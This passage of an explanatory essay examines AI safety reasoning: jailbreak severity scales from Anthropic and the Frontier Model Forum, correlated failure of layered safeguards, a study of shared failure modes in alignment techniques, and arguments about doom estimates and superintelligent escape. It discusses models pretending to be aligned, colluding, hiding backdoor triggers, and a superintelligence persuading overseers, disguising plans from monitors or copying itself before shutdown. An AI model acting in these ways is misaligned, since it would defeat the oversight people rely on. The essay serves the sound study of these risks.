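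If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been serious. Today the same output would score zero for capability gain, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

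The level assigned to Amazon's finding depends heavily on this score. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, and the technique can do no more than Amazon reported, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, regardless of how simple the technique was to use or how easy it apparently was to discover. But if the technique could reach even somewhat harder vulnerabilities, the gain would be above zero, and the technique's simplicity would count heavily towards a higher level.

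In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar scale. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the scale is Version 1.0 and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

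The Forum's scale scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four measures. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious it is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The total leads to a final rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can affect that rating.

Suppose a specialist team finds a jailbreak that gets a model to discover vulnerabilities, and the same jailbreak, unchanged, also gets it to write malware. The model performs as well as it would with no safeguards, so the capability gain is 3. The scope is 3 because the technique works in two unrelated categories of cyberattack. But an expert has to guide the model throughout, so ease of deployment is 0. The team needed a privileged account and a lot of computing power to find the technique, so ease of discovery is 0.

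| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team finds the jailbreak | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Somebody publishes it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Somebody builds a tool that lets novices use it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The jailbreak unlocks the same tasks throughout, so a tester who recorded only whether it was universal would see no change, even though its total score doubles. But the total alone can't determine the rating. A trivial trick that anyone can look up and use, but that unlocks only one task and provides nothing new, would score 0, 0, 3 and 3, for a total of 6. The specialist team's jailbreak had the same total at the start. The limit on jailbreaks with no capability gain keeps the two from getting the same rating.

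The highest score for scope requires only two unrelated categories, so it doesn't mean that a jailbreak works for most harmful requests. It also doesn't mean that the jailbreak works on other models. Scores for capability gain go out of date as other tools improve, so a rating is only meaningful with its date.

These scales are useful only if people trust whoever does the scoring. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, and Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar, though it couldn't confirm that the company helped to write the later one. In July, Techzine had already described Anthropic as trying to write the rulebook for the whole industry. A developer using a sensible scale can still score its own jailbreaks too low, especially on capability gain, which depends on tests that outsiders may not be able to repeat.

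On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the government set up its own process to collect jailbreak reports, assess their severity and decide on a proportionate response. It also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet developers every month. With such a process, officials could themselves have compared Fable 5 with weaker models and tested Amazon's technique on harder code.

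## If each safeguard against AI catastrophe could fail, could they all fail together?

Safeguards usually could all fail together, but this doesn't follow from the fact that each one could fail. In a raffle with one prize, any ticket could win, but they can't all win. How likely safeguards are to fail together depends on whether they share weaknesses, and a list of their separate failures doesn't show whether they do.

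Logicians write ◇ for "it is possible that". If F(s) means "safeguard *s* fails", the step from ∀s ◇F(s) (each safeguard could fail) to ◇∀s F(s) (they could all fail at once) is invalid. This is the pessimistic shift with possible situations in place of attacks. Each safeguard fails in some possible situation, but not necessarily the same one. As before, only the reverse step is valid.

Suppose one filter reads only the first 1,000 tokens of a prompt, so it misses harmful requests only in longer prompts. A second filter is unreliable on short texts and misses harmful requests only in prompts of under 500 tokens. Each filter could fail, but they can't both fail on the same prompt.

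Pairs like this are probably rare. A filter and a human reviewer whose failures are independent could still miss the same attack. The chance of this is the product of their individual chances of missing it, which is small but above zero. So most real sets of safeguards could all fail together, and the important disagreement is about how likely that is.

### How often three layers fail at once

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Safety researchers often picture it with James Reason's "Swiss cheese model", in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested "independent and overlapping layers of defence" for general-purpose AI, and the benefit depends heavily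 on the layers being independent.

Suppose an AI system has three layers of defence, and each misses 10% of attacks. An attack succeeds only if all three miss it.

| How the failures are related | Attacks that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| No attack gets past all three | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 0.1% |
| A shared weakness defeats all three 5% of the time, and the remaining failures are independent | about 5% |
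| The failures always coincide | 10% |

In the third row, the shared weakness accounts for half of each layer's misses. Each layer must then miss about 5.3% of the other attacks to miss 10% overall. Only about 0.014% of all attacks get past all three layers without using the shared weakness, so nearly all of the total comes from that weakness. The total is 50 times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

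A tester who measured each layer separately would find a 10% miss rate every time and couldn't tell which row was true. To find out, the tester has to run the same attacks against all the layers and count how often the layers fail together. The second layer misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first if the failures are independent, but about 53% if the layers share the weakness.

The table can also help a developer choose which layer to add next. In the third row, adding a fourth layer that misses only 10% of attacks but has the same weakness leaves the total miss rate at about 5%. Adding one that misses half of all attacks, but independently of the other layers, cuts it to 2.5%.

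All these percentages are for a fixed mix of attacks, but a real attacker can look for attacks that beat the whole system. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack aimed at a whole pipeline of filters succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests, compared with 0% for an earlier attack.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Filters guard against people who misuse a model, while alignment techniques are meant to stop the AI system itself from pursuing harmful aims. Much of the argument about catastrophe concerns whether these techniques would all fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025) appear to have been the first to study that question directly, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

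They start from a calculation like the one above. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure is less safe than ten independent techniques that each have a 10% chance, because all ten would fail only once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 10%, and nine of them add no safety.

Dung and Mai then chose seven techniques and seven *failure modes*, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For each of the 49 combinations, they judged whether the condition could undermine the technique, using the published literature and running no experiments.

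Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the raters with an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

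The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal to build systems that explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

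| Condition | Techniques it could undermine | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | iterated amplification, Scientist AI | debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
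| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task isn't much easier than doing it | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | all except Scientist AI | |

Every technique appears in at least one row of the table, but no row contains all seven. If we replace attacks with conditions, the weaker claim is therefore true of this table and the stronger claim is false. The last condition comes closest to making the stronger claim true, since its row contains six of the seven techniques.

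The result is much worse for the three techniques that are easiest to use today, because five of the seven conditions could undermine all three. Dung and Mai's explanation is that all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge amount of text, and rely on somebody being able to judge the model's work. A company that used all three would have fewer independent layers than it appeared to.

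They also cite a case in which several techniques did fail together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied language models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Combining human feedback, training on good examples and training on adversarial prompts did not remove the behaviour.

Even if no single condition undermines all seven techniques, two together might. Dangerous generalisation could defeat six of them, and an unwillingness to pay for safety could rule out the seventh, Scientist AI. Both conditions could easily hold at once. In the second case, Scientist AI might work well and still protect nobody if companies built something cheaper.

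The most promising combination in the paper is debate and representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's gaps, but both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai overlook this in their summary of results, where they describe representation engineering as prone only to deception, although they earlier call dangerous generalisation a key failure mode for it.

The table differs from the text in other places too. Sudden gains in ability are a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text but are marked as unclear in the table. Iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion according to the text, but not according to the table. Changing the table to match the text would make the overlap somewhat larger, but still no condition would undermine all seven techniques.

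The study has more basic limits, most of which Dung and Mai acknowledge. The overlap they find depends on which techniques and conditions they chose, and they left out monitoring, safety evaluations and government controls, which might fail for quite different reasons. Some of the seven techniques may also be impossible to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, and Scientist AI would need a new kind of training.

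Knowing that two techniques share a failure condition also isn't enough to work out how often they fail together. Both could be vulnerable to deceptive models and still catch different ones. To estimate probabilities from the table, researchers would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it holds. Still, somebody who argues that all the safeguards would fail together needs this kind of evidence about what causes the failures, beyond showing that each technique has some weakness.

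### Multiplying the layers in an estimate of doom

Some estimates of the risk from AI treat humanity's whole future as a stack of safeguards. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard.
- Humanity bans the development of extremely powerful AI.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
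- People reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the probability of this by multiplying the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*, and so on. With a 50% chance of failure at each step, the result is 6.25%.

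This calculation doesn't rely on inferring "all could fail" from "each could fail", or on assuming that the failures are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar calculation. The conditional probabilities should already account for any connection between the layers. Someone could still go wrong by thinking about each layer separately, choosing 50% for each, and multiplying.

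In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, Grossi (2025) shows how much this could matter. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half the probability of successful oversight comes from such methods. If alignment fails, they no longer work, and the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%. The overall risk rises by half, to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Grossi gets 10.4% if oversight methods are instead split equally among those that depend on a successful ban, those that need aligned AI and those that need neither.

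These numbers come from treating unknown options as equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial, but their direction seems right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne first describe the challenges to their four layers as structurally independent, then acknowledge that some challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI system in conflict with humanity would be both misaligned and harder to control, so a failure of alignment is some reason to expect oversight to fail too.

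The estimate could also be too high, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. Grossi calculates that adding one layer with a 50% chance of failure would cut the original estimate to about 3.1%, and that adding four such layers would cut it to about 0.4%. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply to a similar objection from Leonard Dung. They accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high.

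So the rule for multiplying is sound, but the inputs are very uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with catastrophic AI risk, where experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

### The doomed climber

A stranger argument is that safeguards could make catastrophe worse by delaying it. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent her eventual fall. Refusing would be kinder, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

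The version about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse than not doing it.

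It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion most people will reject. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure, so the first premise doesn't mean that human extinction is certain.

The word "certain" could be read in two ways. Let *m* be a set of safety measures and O(e,m) mean "failure *e* occurs if we adopt *m*". The premise could be that for every set of measures, some failure occurs, ∀m ∃e O(e,m), or that one particular failure occurs whichever set we adopt, ∃e ∀m O(e,m).

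The argument needs only the first of these. Its third premise is that we should expect AI's power at the first failure to differ depending on whether safety measures are in place. The first failure with safety measures and the first failure without them are normally different events, so the argument doesn't depend on a disaster that no measure can prevent, and it doesn't commit a quantifier shift at this point.

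An unstoppable disaster would weaken the argument. If the same failure came first whatever we did, and AI was equally powerful in every case, safety measures wouldn't make AI more powerful at the time of the first failure, so the third premise would be false. If the unstoppable disaster came later, safety measures could still prevent smaller disasters before it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall by 2,000. The first failure is then worse but the overall outcome is better, contrary to the second premise.

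The argument needs only the weaker reading, but even that is demanding, because *m* has to cover every set of measures under discussion. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the paper overlooks the measure many safety advocates care about most, stopping or pausing development. In the climber example, this would be persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do mention, as a reply worth exploring, that humanity might choose not to build such AI, and they suggest that their argument could support a ban on some research. The argument is therefore best understood as one against measures that allow AI to keep becoming more powerful.

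They sort the other replies into three groups. *Optimists* reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. *Mitigators* reject the second and try to limit the damage of a failure, as a net would for the climber. *Holists* object that the argument covers only the first failure, when it should also cover everything that follows.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue against the optimists that all safety mechanisms depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as programmers, regulators and physical off switches, and that there is a limit to how reliable these can be. They add that near-perfect safety requires very precise control while causing damage doesn't, and that even if safety usually keeps up with danger, it may fall behind for a while.

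The argument from bottlenecks could involve a quantifier shift. Even if every mechanism has a bottleneck that limits its reliability, it doesn't follow that the same limit applies to all of them together. If no mechanism can be more than 90% reliable, a stack of three independent mechanisms could still be 99.9% reliable, and a stack of six could be 99.9999% reliable. Dung and Mai draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same bottlenecks, which they treat as a reason to use several techniques. A bottleneck would limit the reliability of the whole stack only if the mechanisms shared it, as they would if one group of managers could switch them all off. Some organisations may well be like this, but the paper doesn't show that every possible arrangement would be.

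Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply to the mitigators that damage is harder to undo than to cause, and that mitigation can delay a failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures would both prevent and soften failures, like handles on a cliff that a climber can grab as she falls. With enough handles, a fall from higher up might do less harm.

One holist argument is that people might learn more from a serious first failure and so avoid later ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that the same reasoning applies to each later climb, though they admit in a footnote that there is no decisive argument against someone who thinks one bad fall would end all climbing. Another holist argument is that the benefits of advanced AI could outweigh the disasters, but they consider this too speculative to rely on. In reply to the terrorist example, they deny that we can be completely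 sure of a final catastrophe, and suggest that preventing smaller accidents might attract more funding and bring that catastrophe closer.

The conclusion also depends on how certain failure is. Suppose that without a safety measure, a failure is certain and will kill 10,000 people. With the measure, any failure would come later and kill 30,000, but it might never come. The measure reduces expected deaths if it brings the probability of failure below one in three, and increases them if the probability stays above that. So the argument can still hold if the first premise is somewhat doubtful, but safety measures are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than they increase the damage.

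### Could a superintelligence get round any safeguard?

Pessimists often claim that for any safety measure, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could find a way round it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a closely related claim about human overseers, shutdown switches and other safeguards: "Each of these bottlenecks allows some risk to seep through". It doesn't follow from this alone that all the safeguards could fail at once.

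They support the pessimistic conclusion with a further premise. They ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, and small risks add up over that time. If the risk of destruction is 0.1% every year and each year is independent, the total risk is about 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. This argument is valid, and it allows a different combination of failures to cause the disaster in each possible future.

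The argument works only if the yearly risk doesn't fall quickly towards zero. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think such a decline is unlikely because developers will keep building on safe systems to make more powerful and less controllable ones.

A shared weakness makes disaster more likely when three layers guard against the same attack, but a shared cause can lower the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand years that each carry a 0.1% risk. If everything depends on whether one design is sound, and there is a 0.1% chance that it isn't, the risk over the whole period could still be 0.1%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow for this when they write that small risks tend to accumulate if they aren't perfectly correlated.

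The claim about superintelligence can also support a valid argument without relying on thousands of years. Let *P* be a whole package of safeguards, all in use together:

- For every package *P* that people could adopt, there is a plan that would defeat *P*.
- Whatever package people adopt, the superintelligence will find such a plan and carry it out before anyone stops it.
- So whatever package people adopt, the superintelligence will defeat it.

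The superintelligence acts after people have chosen their safeguards, so its plan can depend on the package. It doesn't need one plan that defeats every package. The first premise therefore makes only the weaker claim, that for every package there is some plan that defeats it, and the argument doesn't commit a quantifier shift.

The first premise, however, is about packages of safeguards, while examples of superintelligent escapes are usually about single measures. An AI might be able to persuade a human overseer, disguise its plans from a monitor, or copy itself before anyone pressed a shutdown button. It doesn't follow that it could do all three in one attempt. The monitor might detect the messages the AI uses to persuade the overseer. To extend these examples to packages, the pessimist needs a reason to think that the AI can combine its methods or that the safeguards share a weakness.

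The safeguards could plausibly share a weakness, because people design, operate and can override all of them, and a superintelligence might be able to deceive or persuade people. This would make the pessimist's argument considerably stronger, but the pessimist would still have to show that the weakness affects every package of safeguards, including those that require many people to agree or that keep the AI from communicating with most of those people.

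Greater intelligence makes it easier to find a way round a safeguard if one exists, but one might not exist. The erase-and-check guarantee described earlier holds for every suffix within its limit, however clever the attacker. Such guarantees are narrow, and nobody has one that covers everything a superintelligence might do. The argument also applies only to systems that somebody builds, so it doesn't apply if a ban stops people from building them.

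### Would good AIs stop the harmful ones?

Optimists often reply that for every harmful AI there will be a good AI to stop it. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised a similar possibility as one way humanity might survive, not as a prediction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne summarise his scenario as one where "the aligned AIs are able to constrain the misaligned", and are willing to add it to their list as a fifth survival story.

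If, for each harmful AI, some good AI actually stops it before it does serious damage, then no harmful AI does serious damage, even if a different good AI is responsible each time. The optimist's argument is valid and involves no quantifier shift, because it doesn't require one good AI that stops every harmful AI.

But "for every harmful AI there is a good AI that *could* stop it" is a much weaker premise. Suppose there are three harmful AIs and two good ones, and either good AI could stop any harmful one, but only one at a time. If all three harmful AIs act at once, at least one will get through. An optimist who concludes that all the harmful AIs could be stopped together because each could be stopped has made the possibility mistake in the other direction.

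If each good AI can handle only one harmful AI at a time, there are enough defenders exactly when, for every group of harmful AIs that might act at once, the number of good AIs that could stop at least one member is no smaller than the group. The mathematician Philip Hall proved in 1935 that a condition of this form is necessary and sufficient for assigning a different partner to each member. In the example, the group of three has only two possible defenders, so the condition fails.

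The aligned AIs must also notice the threat in time and be willing to act. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add reasons why even many aligned AIs might not be enough. The two sides might fight instead of bargaining, and people might not survive the conflict. Misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity despite the opposition. And if making an AI safe also makes it less capable, the aligned AIs could be weaker than the misaligned ones.

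They also consider a simple model in which having many superintelligent AIs is safer than having one. Each AI has probability *p* of being aligned, so if there is only one, humanity survives with probability *p*. If there are many, a proportion of about *p* will be aligned. If the AIs bargain peacefully, the aligned ones get about that share of the world's resources, and humanity survives.

This model assumes that the AIs don't all turn out the same way. Suppose there are ten, each with a 50% chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 0.1% chance that none is aligned. But if all ten come from the same training method, and that method works either for all of them or for none, there is a 50% chance that none is aligned, so ten AIs give no more protection than one.

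Dung and Mai's results make this a serious concern, because the alignment techniques that are easiest for developers to use today share most of their failure modes. AI systems from different companies may therefore be less independent than they look. The optimistic argument would be stronger if developers used techniques that fail under different conditions, and if tests showed that AIs trained with one technique could detect and stop AIs on which another had failed.
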